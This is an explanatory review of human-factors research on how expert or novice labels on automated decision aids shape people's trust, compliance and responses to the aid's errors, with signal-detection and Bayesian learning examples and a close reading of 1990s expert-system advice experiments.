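# Expert and novice labels for automated decision aids and their effect on trust, compliance and reactions to error

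## What a pedigree label is and how its effects are measured

A decision aid gives a person a recommendation or diagnosis and leaves the final decision to that person. Examples include a scanner that flags suspicious luggage and a medical program that suggests a diagnosis. People usually learn something about a decision aid before they use it, such as who built it, what knowledge it draws on, and where it is already used. Researchers use "pedigree" to mean the expertise that such a description claims for an adviser. An expert label presents the adviser as highly capable and a novice label presents it as limited, regardless of its actual accuracy. Since the 1990s, psychologists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have run experiments to measure how much these descriptions change what people do with the advice.

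The basic experiment varies the description of an aid while keeping the aid itself the same. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, asked students to look for enemy targets in noisy simulated radar images, each shown for one second, with help from a detection program. Some students read that a small technical college had developed the program, and others read that the nation's top military research firm had. Both groups used the same program, so any difference in how they treated its advice came from the description or from chance.

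Experiments like this test whether an expert label makes people follow the aid more at the start, before they have seen how well it performs, and whether errors later make them give up on a supposed expert faster than on a supposed novice with the same record. People might be more forgiving of an aid with a good reputation, or they might hold it to a standard it cannot meet, especially if they already expect machines to be nearly perfect (an expectation known as the perfect automation schema).

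### Claimed expertise, accuracy, source and the user's own skill

A system's claimed expertise may not match its accuracy. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that a system can deserve trust without seeming to, or seem to deserve it when it does not. Outside the laboratory, claimed expertise and accuracy often go together because good makers tend to build good products, so it is reasonable to give a label some weight. The experiments deliberately separate the two, but not always completely, because text that praises a system's test results is a claim about its accuracy as well as its standing.

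Pedigree also differs from source, which is whether the description presents the adviser as a person or a machine. The title of Madhavan (2005), *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, lists the two as separate factors, along with reliability. A study that compares a human expert with a program given no description changes both source and pedigree, so it cannot show which one affected people's responses.

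The user's own expertise is separate from the expertise a label attributes to the aid. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not predict how readily they said yes. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to the influence of a recommendation. Their "experts" were members of the public with more task knowledge than others, so the result may not apply to radiologists or baggage screeners.

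### Trust, perceived reliability, compliance and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards depending on an adviser, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Perceived reliability is a narrower judgement, a person's estimate of how often the adviser is right. Researchers can check an estimate of 60% against the adviser's record, but not a trust rating of five out of seven. Everett and colleagues note that many trust scales include questions about whether the system is reliable, so the two measures overlap in practice.

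Compliance and reliance are behaviour. Compliance means acting as the aid advises when it signals that something is present or wrong. Reliance means acting as the aid advises when it signals that nothing is. Both are conditional probabilities:

compliance = P(person reports a threat, given that the aid raises an alarm)

reliance = P(person reports no threat, given that the aid is silent)

Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, measure compliance and reliance more strictly, counting only cases in which the person follows the aid without checking the raw images. They call these blind compliance and blind reliance. A person who checks the images, sees a threat and reports it has agreed with the aid but may not have depended on it.

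Compliance and reliance are worth measuring separately because false alarms give people reason to doubt an aid's alarms, while misses give them reason to doubt its silence. The two are not fully independent, however. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), compliance was fairly stable when the trustworthiness of the aid's silences changed, but reliance responded to the trustworthiness of both its silences and its alarms.

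Some experiments cannot distinguish compliance from reliance. Spain's program always indicated that a target could be present and varied only its stated confidence (25%, 50% or 75%), so participants never had a silence to rely on. Spain measured compliance as the share of trials on which participants answered "target present", so a participant who often gave that answer for any reason would look compliant.

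People's answers to trust questionnaires often don't match their behaviour. Lee and See explain this with a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape actions. Trust is an attitude, so workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability can all keep a person from acting on it. Someone may also follow an aid they distrust, for example when they can't make out a blurred image and have nothing better to go on.

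In Spain's data, participants complied more often when the program was 50% confident in its diagnosis than when it was 25% confident (54% versus 36%), but their average trust in the diagnosis did not differ reliably (2.57 versus 2.49 on a five-point scale). The stated confidence matched the real odds of a target, so participants may simply have followed the odds. They also lost only one point for a wrong answer.

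Patton and Wickens (2024) found the same pattern in a literature review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, which reported a low average correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, also found notably low correlations among 149 people, whose behaviour followed the reliability stated in the instructions. This finding matters for labels because something people read beforehand can affect their decisions even when their trust ratings poorly predict who will follow the aid. A questionnaire result, whether an effect or a null, is therefore poor evidence of whether a label changed people's decisions.

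### Sensitivity and response bias

Compliance rates measure how often people follow an aid's alarms, but not whether they follow the right ones. Signal detection theory addresses this by sorting yes-or-no decisions into four outcomes. For a baggage screener, stopping a bag that contains contraband is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Stopping a harmless bag is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection.

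The hit rate *H* is the share of contraband bags that the screener stops. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless bags that the screener stops. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two standard formulas:

*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Here Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well a person tells contraband from harmless contents. It is zero when the person cannot tell them apart and rises as they get better at it. Response bias, *c*, measures how much evidence the person demands before saying yes. Researchers call the bias liberal when *c* is negative, meaning the person says yes readily, and conservative when *c* is positive. These measures separate sensitivity from bias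 exactly only if the evidence follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds of bag, and researchers cannot test that assumption with yes-or-no data.

One of Stanislaw and Todorov's examples is similar to the case of a label. Analyses of jury decisions found that the judge's definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. The definition contained no information about the defendant, just as a description of who built a luggage scanner contains no information about the next bag.

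### A worked example with 100 bags

Suppose 100 bags pass a checkpoint and 30 of them contain contraband. The aid is right about 70% of the bags of each kind.

| | Aid raises an alarm | Aid is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | 21 hits | 9 misses | 30 |
| No contraband | 21 false alarms | 49 correct rejections | 70 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

A screener who complies with every alarm stops 42 of 100 bags, and 21 of those searches are needless. If the screener also relies on the aid whenever it is silent, they miss 9 items. That leaves 70 correct decisions, the same number a screener would get by waving every bag through and catching nothing, so accuracy alone is a poor guide.

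The screener now also sees the X-ray image, and the figures below cover only the 42 bags that set off an alarm. The figures are invented to illustrate a pure shift in bias.

| The 42 bags with an alarm | Novice label | Expert label |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband bags stopped (of 21) | 14 | 17 |
| Harmless bags stopped (of 21) | 4 | 7 |
| Compliance | 18 of 42 (43%) | 24 of 42 (57%) |
| Correct decisions | 31 | 31 |
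| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Response bias (*c*) | 0.22 | −0.22 |

Under the expert label, the screener complies more and catches three more items, but also makes three more needless searches, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. The screener's ability to tell bags with contraband from bags without it has not changed. The label has only lowered the amount of evidence the screener needs to stop a bag.

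Spain's experiment showed a similar pattern. Average *c* was −0.17 under the expert label and −0.03 under the novice label, and the expert group raised more false alarms, but overall detection scores did not differ reliably. Benk and Miller found that receiving AI recommendations lowered *c* compared with working alone, but left *d′* about the same.

A shift in bias can be appropriate. At an airport, missing a weapon is far worse than making a needless search, so the expert label in the example would have helped. Some shift is sensible in any case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out the standard result that a person with an aid does best with two thresholds, a lower one after an alarm and a higher one after silence. An expert label could push the two further apart. This would improve decisions over all 100 bags if the person had been giving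 a good aid too little weight, but would harm them if the aid is worse than the label suggests. Computing a single *c* over all trials can completely hide the change, because the lower threshold after alarms and the higher one after silence may cancel out.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same mathematics to the advice itself. The signal to detect is correct advice, so *d′* measures how well a person tells good advice from bad, and a negative *c* indicates a general tendency to accept advice. Under that model, this tendency helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. This *c* is easy to confuse with the *c* for detecting targets, because accepting an aid's "no target" advice means answering "no".

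### What each design can measure

In the simplest design, people read a description of a system and rate it. *Whose Wisdom?* (2025), for instance, examined how snap judgements of a system depend on whether it uses machine learning or the wisdom of a crowd, and on how much data it has. Such ratings measure people's expectations, but they can't show how people react to an error because participants haven't seen the system make one.

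Measuring how a label changes reactions to error requires people to use the aid over many trials and learn after each one whether they were right. The results can show a larger drop, a crossover, or both. In a larger drop, trust or compliance falls further from its starting point under the expert label than under the novice label. In a crossover, people end up trusting or following the expert-labelled aid less than an equally accurate novice-labelled one. If compliance goes from 80% to 60% under the expert label and from 65% to 60% under the novice label, there is a larger drop but no crossover. This is weak evidence that people react more strongly to an expert's errors, since both groups may just have learned how good the aid is, with the expert group starting higher. Such learning is a less likely explanation for a crossover, because the expert group ends up below the novice group.

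Behaviour also changes over repeated trials when the aid has no label. Schuler and Yang had 41 students complete 100 trials with an aid whose accuracy they did not know, and average blind compliance rose from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last. By the end, 31 of the 41 were blindly following either more than 90% of the alarms or less than 10%. If a label moved a few people from one of these groups to the other, the average would change slightly, just as it would if everyone's compliance changed a little.

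Another design gives each participant two advisers. In *Who's the real expert here?*, participants chose a route for a military convoy with advice from a human and an automated adviser, which were described as having different pedigrees. When the advisers disagree, the choice shows which one influences the participant more. However, a participant who sides with the expert might have followed the novice just as willingly if it had been the only adviser.

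Studies of real use have real stakes and trained users, unlike laboratory studies with students, but they rarely isolate the label's effect. A hospital or an army normally introduces a system as expert because it believes the system is accurate, and it trains people to use it accordingly, so reputation, accuracy and training change together.

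## Theories of what an expert label should do

Nearly all accounts of how people use an expert label predict that people will trust and follow an expert-labelled aid more at the start. The accounts differ on what happens once the aid makes a mistake.

### Trust by category and reputation

Lee and See distinguish three processes by which people come to trust a machine. In the analytic process, people watch the machine work and figure out when it is reliable. In the affective process, they react emotionally when it meets or breaks their expectations. In the analogical process, they place the machine in a familiar category and trust it as much as they usually trust that category. For example, people trust engineers they have never met because they trust the education and regulation behind the profession. An expert label encourages people to judge an aid in the same way, which takes far less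 effort than keeping track of its successes and failures.

Analogical trust should raise compliance from the first trial, when people have little other evidence. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators read a description of what some automation was for. The operators' trust in its purpose was high early on, when they had seen little of its performance.

They also argue that trust based on a category can be fragile. People use the category to predict how a system will normally behave, so their trust may collapse if something abnormal happens or if the system turns out not to belong in the category. Their evidence is that trust between people fell substantially when researchers removed the binding contracts that had supported it. If the same holds for machines, people might forgive an error that any expert could make, but abruptly lose trust when they decide that the aid was never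 an expert.

### The label as a peripheral cue

The Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion by Petty and Cacioppo, also treats a label as a low-effort cue. In Spain's summary, people who are motivated and confident in their ability to evaluate advice take a "central route" and examine its content. People with less motivation take a "peripheral route" and judge the advice by surface features, such as the adviser's supposed expertise. Dijkstra used the model in 1999 to explain why people followed wrong advice from an expert system.

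The model predicts that an expert label will most influence people who are tired, busy or unable to judge the advice for themselves. Its predictions about what happens after an error are less definite. People who aren't examining the advice may not notice that it was wrong, and may go on complying. Clear feedback could instead prompt them to start examining it, and the label would then lose its influence. The gap between expert and novice labels would shrink, but there is no obvious reason under this model for people to end up complying less with the expert-labelled aid than with the novice-labelled one.

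### The perfect automation schema

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the perfect automation schema in 2002 to explain why people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to neglect the automated aids, as Lee and See report. Dzindolet's group proposed that people who expect a machine to be nearly perfect notice and remember its errors, and so underestimate its reliability. In the group's wider theory, people compare the aid's perceived reliability with their own, so underestimating the aid can lead them to work alone even when it is better than they are.

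The schema concerns machines in general. To apply it to labels, Spain also assumes that people expect more of an expert system than of a novice one, and therefore judge its errors more harshly. If people expected near-perfection from every machine, an expert label would do little to raise their expectations. Rieger and colleagues have since argued for an "imperfect automation schema" instead. Spain also suggests that people look for information that confirms their expectations, but this would tend to protect trust in the expert-labelled aid, since even a mediocre aid has plenty of successes for them to notice.

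*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* divides the schema into high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the idea that automation either works or doesn't. High expectations could raise initial trust, while all-or-none thinking could make a single error reduce it sharply.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, measured both parts in 130 people, who then completed 100 trials of a drone surveillance task. An automated detector that was right on 62% to 70% of trials helped them look for threats, and they rated their trust in it after every trial. Chung and Yang sorted them into three groups: 91 people whose trust changed much as a Bayesian learning model predicted, 25 "disbelievers" whose trust was low throughout, and 14 "oscillators" whose trust swung widely.

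The results give the schema little support. The groups' average scores for high expectations ranged from 1.55 to 2.14 out of 5, so most participants did not claim to expect near-perfect automation. The disbelievers had the lowest expectations, but they should have had the highest if their disbelief came from disappointed hopes. All-or-none thinking did not differ reliably between the groups. However, the study compared people using an unlabelled aid, and a label might still raise low expectations.

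### Violated expectations

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) compares two general theories of how expectations affect people's judgments of an AI system. In contrast theory, people react to the difference between what they expected and what they got, so an aid that is right 70% of the time seems worse to someone who expected 90% than to someone who expected 60%. In assimilation theory, people adjust their perceptions to fit their expectations, so the person who expected 90% still sees the aid more favourably. Because every AI system eventually makes mistakes, contrast theory predicts that an expert-labelled aid will be rated higher than a novice-labelled one at first and lower later. Assimilation theory predicts that the expert-labelled aid will continue to be rated higher.

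Some findings suggest that faults reduce trust more when they are surprising. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found in driving-simulator experiments that malfunctions lowered trust temporarily, but not among people in a high-transparency condition. People may react more calmly to a fault when they understand what a system can and cannot do. If so, trust should fall less after an error when an expert label states the aid's limits than when it presents the aid as perfect.

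In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people working with a robot that made mistakes lost more trust after a failure when the previous failure had been mild than when it had been severe. The paper attributes this to a violated expectation of stability. But a severe failure had probably already lowered trust, leaving less to lose, so the second drop could be smaller without any special reaction to surprise.

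### A good reputation as an excuse for errors

The rival view is that a good reputation protects an adviser who makes an error. People might blame an expert's error on bad luck or an unusually hard case, but treat the same error by a novice as proof of poor ability. Compliance would then fall less after an error under the expert label, and there would be no crossover.

Lee and See describe some experimental evidence for this. People generally respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. But the gossip was about accuracy, and people might not give an aid the same benefit of the doubt just because a prestigious laboratory built it.

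Reputation could also protect an aid by making people less watchful. Lee and See note that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can continue to grow despite occasional faults. Experiments that give participants feedback after each trial on whether the aid was right largely prevent this, so they may underestimate how much a reputation protects an aid in ordinary use, where many errors go unnoticed.

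An early advantage in trust can last. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people who were more inclined to trust automation beforehand still trusted it more after 40 trials, even controlling for its reliability. They may have excused its errors, or 40 trials may have been too few to erase a difference in starting expectations.

### A simple learning model

A simple model with invented starting expectations shows how far ordinary learning can account for the idea that "errors hurt experts more".

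A Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), can represent what a person believes about an aid's accuracy before using it. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) interprets α as the number of successes the person expects in advance and β as the number of failures. It is as if the person had already seen that many of each. Every success adds one to α and every failure adds one to β, so after *s* successes and *f* failures:

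expected accuracy = (α + *s*) / (α + β + *s* + *f*)

The sum α + β is the weight of the starting expectation, meaning how firmly the person holds it. Beta(18, 2) and Beta(180, 20) both start at 90%, but ten straight failures reduce the first to 60% and the second to only 86%.

Suppose an expert label leads users to hold a Beta(18, 2) expectation of an aid's accuracy, and a novice label leads them to hold a Beta(12, 8) expectation. Both expectations have a weight of 20, and both aids are actually right 70% of the time.

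| Starting expectation | At the start | After 14 right in 20 | After 70 right in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, Beta(18, 2) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Novice, Beta(12, 8) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Over 100 trials, expected accuracy falls by 17 percentage points under the expert label and rises by 8 under the novice label, because both expectations are moving towards 70%. After those trials, expected accuracy is still higher under the expert label.

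A single error also lowers expected accuracy more for the expert-labelled aid. If expected accuracy is *m* and its weight is *n*, one error lowers it by *m*/(*n* + 1), so a first error lowers it by 4.3 points for the expert-labelled aid and 2.9 for the novice-labelled aid. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that, among people watching a robot clear a table, those who trusted it more appeared to lose more trust when it failed.

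One success raises expected accuracy by (1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 points for the expert-labelled aid. A failure thus moves the expectation nine times as far as a success, although both carry the same weight in the model. Anyone who expects an aid to be right more than half the time will show some of this asymmetry, so the asymmetry alone is not evidence that people are unusually sensitive to errors.

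### When the expert-labelled aid falls behind

A crossover cannot happen in this model if the two starting expectations have equal weight. Both labels lead people to add the same successes and failures to the same total, so whichever aid starts ahead stays ahead. Unequal weights can reverse the order, as in this second example:

| Starting expectation | At the start | After 14 right in 20 | After 70 right in 100 |
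|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, Beta(9.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Novice, Beta(80, 20) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

In this case, people expect more of the expert-labelled aid at first but revise that expectation more easily, because it has a weight of 10, compared with 100 for the novice. Their expectations of the two aids are equal after 20 trials, and after that they expect less of the expert-labelled one.

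A little algebra gives the general condition. After *N* trials in which the aid was right at a rate *r*, the distance between expected accuracy and that rate is:

(*m* − *r*) × *n* / (*n* + *N*)

If both expectations start above the observed rate, the expert expectation starts further from it. It can drop below the novice expectation only by moving toward the observed rate faster, so it must have the smaller weight. If the observed rate lies between the two expectations, as in the first example, no choice of weights can produce a crossover. If both expectations start below the observed rate, the novice-labelled aid can overtake the expert-labelled one, but only because it performs better than expected.

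An expert label may or may not create a less firmly held expectation than a novice label. People may doubt a manufacturer's boast and find an admission of limited ability easier to believe, but an expert label with a respected institution's name on it might create a firmer expectation. People can also have quite firm expectations of unlabelled aids. In the Bayesian group that Chung and Yang identified, the average fitted starting expectation carried roughly the weight of 170 trials.

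A crossover could also occur because errors count for more under the expert label. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, modified the Beta model so that a success adds *w*ₛ to α and a failure adds *w*_f to β. They fitted it to the trust ratings of 39 people working with simulated drones and found that failures generally had the larger weight. When Chung and Yang later fitted the same model, their Bayesian group gave slightly more weight to successes on average (2.21 against 1.88), while the disbelievers gave far more to failures (6.48 against 0.43).

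Extra weight on errors produces a crossover only if it is greater for the expert label. In the first example, if people counted every error twice, the expert-labelled aid would be at 0.59 after 100 trials and the novice-labelled aid at 0.55. If they counted errors twice only under the expert label, the novice-labelled aid would be at 0.68 and a crossover would occur. An expert's errors would need to count only about 1.3 times as much as a novice's for this to happen. Under the excuse account, people instead give an expert's errors less weight. If they gave them half the normal weight, the expert-labelled aid would finish at 0.84, well above its actual accuracy.

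The collapse that Lee and See describe requires a different kind of starting belief. Suppose someone is 90% sure that an aid is a true expert, which would be right 95% of the time, and otherwise thinks it is an overrated product that would be right 55% of the time. Their expected accuracy starts at 0.91. After 14 correct answers in 20, Bayes' rule leaves only a 3% chance that the aid is a true expert, so the errors have discredited the label, and expected accuracy falls to 0.56. That is below the 0.65 for the novice-labelled aid in the first example, even though this person has weighed every answer correctly.

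Ordinary learning is enough to produce a larger drop, but a crossover also requires something else, such as a loosely held expectation, extra weight on an expert's errors, or a belief that the label is either true or worthless.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers would first need to measure how firmly people hold their expectations before using the aid. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) did this with 240 people who used a simulated AI assistant. They asked participants how likely the AI was to be right, then what their estimate would be if its next answer were correct and if it were wrong. In the Beta model, the difference between the last two estimates is 1/(*n* + 1), so researchers can calculate the weight *n* from it. Those two estimates would be about 95% and 86% for the loosely held expert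 expectation in the second example, and about 80% and 79% for the firmly held novice expectation.

Biswas and colleagues then compared how much people changed their stated beliefs after each trial with the change that Bayes' rule required. People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required. This is some evidence that people don't generally overreact to an AI's mistakes, although averaging over successes and failures could hide a stronger reaction to failures. The assistant had no expert or novice label. Repeating the procedure with both labels and an identical sequence of errors would show whether people react more strongly to the same error when the assistant is labelled an expert.

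The length of the experiment also matters. A crossover caused by a loosely held expectation is small and temporary. In the second example, with the aid right at a steady 70%, the gap never exceeds three points and eventually disappears, because both expectations approach the aid's true accuracy. A crossover caused by extra weight on errors persists. In Guo and Yang's model, trust in an aid with accuracy *r* eventually settles at:

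*r* *w*ₛ / [*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f]

In this formula, the level at which trust settles doesn't depend on the starting expectation, but it still depends on the weights. For an aid that is right 70% of the time, trust would settle at 0.70 if errors and successes counted equally, and at 0.54 if errors counted twice as much as successes.

Experimenters could also set the aid's accuracy between what people expect of the expert and what they expect of the novice. Under simple Beta learning, a crossover then cannot occur once the aid's record has settled near that accuracy, so a crossover would suggest that people give errors extra weight or no longer believe the label. Asking people afterwards how many errors they saw would help to test the perfect automation schema, which implies that people remember a supposed expert's errors especially well.

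Such a study would need to record compliance as well as perceived reliability. Biswas and colleagues found that people's decisions to use the AI's answer depended mainly on how accurate they believed it to be, and to some extent on their confidence in themselves. Someone who expects to be right 60% of the time alone has reason to follow an aid whether they rate its accuracy at 73% or 68%, so a crossover in perceived reliability could leave compliance unchanged.

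Finally, researchers would need to look at individuals as well as group averages. Disbelievers in Chung and Yang's study typically rated their trust at about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an expert label turned one person in twelve into a disbeliever, the expert group's average in the first example could fall from 0.73 to the novice group's 0.68, even if everyone else kept learning as usual.

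## Experiments on following wrong advice from expert systems

Researchers studied how people respond to supposedly expert machines before anyone compared expert and novice labels. In the 1990s they used programs called expert systems, so participants who were told what kind of adviser they had were also told that it was an expert.

### What an expert system was

An expert system was a program that imitated the reasoning of a human specialist in a narrow field, such as treating infections or applying a particular law. Its builders usually interviewed specialists and recorded their knowledge as production rules, which pair a condition with a conclusion. A sentencing rule might be "IF the offence is theft AND the defendant has no earlier convictions, THEN recommend a fine." The program looked for rules whose conditions matched the facts of the case, added their conclusions to those facts, and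 repeated this until it reached a recommendation. Many expert systems could also display the rules they had used.

The name "expert system" described where the rules came from, but users could easily take it as a promise that the answers would be good. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik reviewed several real projects and complained that the "flamboyant quality" of the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had helped to create unrealistic expectations.

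In an early evaluation of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, specialists approved of just under 75% of its performance. Its developers thought this was low for a truly expert program. But the specialists knew they were assessing a computer, and may have judged it more strictly than they would a colleague.

Law was a natural subject for an experiment on such advice. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, lawyers seemed keen on legal expert systems for much of the 1980s, and projects were still under way in the 1990s, although researchers had begun to realise that law was harder to turn into rules than they had expected. A participant in the 1990s therefore had no particular reason to think it absurd for a computer program to recommend criminal sentences.

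### The same argument from an expert system or a person

In the doctoral thesis *On the use of the computerised decision aids*, Dijkstra (1998) treated the expert system as a "persuasive communicator", meaning that it might persuade people for reasons unrelated to the content of its advice. An experimenter can test this by keeping an argument the same and changing only who is said to have made it.

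Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) tested 84 people in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*. Given the same argument, participants thought expert systems were more objective and rational than human advisers. The participants also thought a problem was easier when the experimenters attributed the advice to an expert system and presented it as production rules.

The second result suggests that a label could affect compliance by changing how easy a problem seems, since someone who thinks a problem is easy has less reason to check the answer. It also suggests that the appearance of the advice matters as well as its supposed origin, since people may be more likely to believe that rules came from a computer if they are laid out in a computer's style.

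These findings are about beliefs, though, and a person can consider an adviser objective and still reject its conclusion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) describe the 1998 experiment as showing that people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it came from an expert system. In their abstract, Dijkstra and colleagues report how participants perceived the advisers and the problems, but give no rate of agreement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people thought well of expert systems than that they followed the systems' advice.

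### Advice that was always wrong

Dijkstra (1999) measured agreement directly in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*. As Spain describes the experiment, participants read three law cases and decided on a sentence in each. They had an attorney's notes, which always contained the correct sentence, and advice from an expert system that had supposedly analysed the facts. Participants did not know that the system's advice was always wrong.

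Of the 71 participants, 36 agreed with the system every time and 35 disagreed at least once. If everyone made one decision in each of the three cases, the overall rate of agreement was between 51% (if those 35 disagreed in every case) and 84% (if each disagreed only once). For comparison, if there had been only two possible sentences in each case and everyone had guessed, about nine of the 71 would have agreed with the system all three times.

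This measure is broader than compliance in the strict sense, because the system recommended a sentence rather than signalling that something was present or wrong. It also counts participants who would have chosen the wrong sentence without help. But the system very likely had some effect, because half the participants went wrong in every case even though the correct sentence was in the notes.

Dijkstra also compared the 36 participants who always agreed with the system's advice to the 35 who did not. Those who always agreed experienced less mental effort, scored lower on recall questions and rated the cases as easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had trusted the system instead, as the Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts for people who judge advice by surface cues.

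The recall scores are the most persuasive part of this evidence because they test what participants remember, whereas people can misjudge how hard they have worked. But participants' own behaviour determined which group they were in, so the differences have more than one possible explanation. Some people may have missed the errors because they put in little effort from the start. Others may have noticed that the system's advice conflicted with the notes and then worked harder to decide between them, which would have made the case seem more difficult and easier to remember. In that case, the extra effort would be partly a result of noticing the error. The group who disagreed was also mixed, since it included people who rejected the advice once and accepted it twice as well as people who rejected it every time.

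Because the system was never right, the experiment cannot show how well people told good advice from bad. Suppose participants followed 70% of the wrong advice. If they would also have followed 70% of correct advice, they could not tell the two apart, and *d′* would be zero. If they would have followed 95% of correct advice, *d′* would be about 1.1, and they would have been exercising some judgement. An experiment needs both correct and incorrect advice to distinguish between these possibilities.

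### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A person can follow wrong advice without being careless. The participants had no record of the system's performance, so they had to decide how much to believe it based on what they had heard about it and their own reading of the case.

Suppose there are two possible sentences, and a participant believes that the system is right with probability *p* and that their own reading of the notes is right with probability *q*. If the two make their errors independently and they disagree about a case, the probability that the system is right is:

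*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

This is more than one half whenever *p* is greater than *q*. For example, someone who expects to be right 70% of the time alone and expects an expert system to be right 90% of the time should put the system's chance of being right at 79% when the two disagree. Following the system would be a sensible decision based on a false belief.

The 1999 experiment was a harsh test of such decisions because the system was always wrong. People rarely meet a professional tool like that, so a habit of trusting such tools would usually serve them better than it did here. The low recall scores count against all of the participants having weighed the notes and the advice in this way, since a person has to read the notes before they can disagree with the system. But the rate of agreement alone does not show that people trusted the system more than they should have,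 given what they knew.

Lawyers and judges might also have behaved differently from the participants. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than members of the public did, and were less accurate as a result. Familiarity with sentencing could raise people's *q*, or at least their confidence in their own reading, and either would make the system's advice less attractive.

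### An expert, or just a computer

Spain reports that Dijkstra thought users came to trust the system faster because of its advertised expertise. As Spain points out, the experiment cannot establish this because it had no comparison with a system of lower claimed expertise. This is the study's main weakness as evidence about labels, since participants may have followed the system because it was presented as an expert or because it was a computer.

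The expert label might well have been unnecessary because the advice already came from a computer. *Credibility and Computing Technology* describes how the public had long held computers in high regard, and how films and books often portrayed them as infallible. If people already expected any computer to be accurate, calling it an expert would have added little. The formula above shows how this could hide a label's effect. The beliefs in this table are invented, and the participant again expects to be right 70% of the time alone.

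| Description of the adviser | Believed accuracy | Chance it is right when it disagrees with the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert system | 90% | 79% |
| Computer program | 85% | 71% |
| Novice-level program | 60% | 39% |

This participant would follow both the expert system and the unlabelled program, but not the novice-level one. An experiment with only the expert system would find high agreement, which a researcher might attribute to the word "expert" even though the participant would have agreed just as often without it. Comparing all three descriptions would show that the novice label lowered agreement and the expert label did not raise it.

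Later work confirms that people can give weight to a machine's advice without any claim that it is an expert. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. Some participants read that the figure was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

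weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on the same advice from people. The description of the algorithm did not call it an expert or mention a prestigious maker. It did say that the algorithm "ran calculations", which may have suggested some competence, but this is a much weaker claim than the name "expert system".

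The 1998 experiment has a related problem. It compared an expert system with human advisers, so the source also changed from person to machine. Participants may have rated the expert system as more objective because they thought that computers have no moods or prejudices, which would be true of even a bad program. Objectivity is also different from expertise, since a novice can be impartial.

Lerch, Prietula and Kulik (1997) studied trust in advice attributed to expert systems and to people of differing expertise. With this design, one can measure how much expertise adds to trust in a human adviser, but the effect may differ for a machine. People might assume that any program on sale is competent but not that a stranger is, so a claim of expertise could raise trust in the stranger more. Measuring the effect for machines requires describing a machine at two or more levels of expertise, which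 Madhavan and Wiegmann later did by adding a novice condition.

### Whether participants learned of the errors

The two later accounts of the 1999 experiment disagree about whether participants knew the system was wrong. Spain writes that it was wrong "unbeknownst to participants". Logg and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people still preferred a machine's advice after seeing it err.

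Spain's account fits the results better. If participants had found out after each case that the advice was wrong, the 36 who always agreed would have followed the system in the third case after seeing it fail in the first two. Some people might do that, but it seems unlikely that half would. Their poor recall also suggests that many had not looked closely enough to notice a problem. The word "see" may have different meanings in the two accounts, because the errors were visible to anyone who compared the advice with the notes. That comparison could have led a participant to suspect an error, but not to know for certain whether the notes or the system was right.

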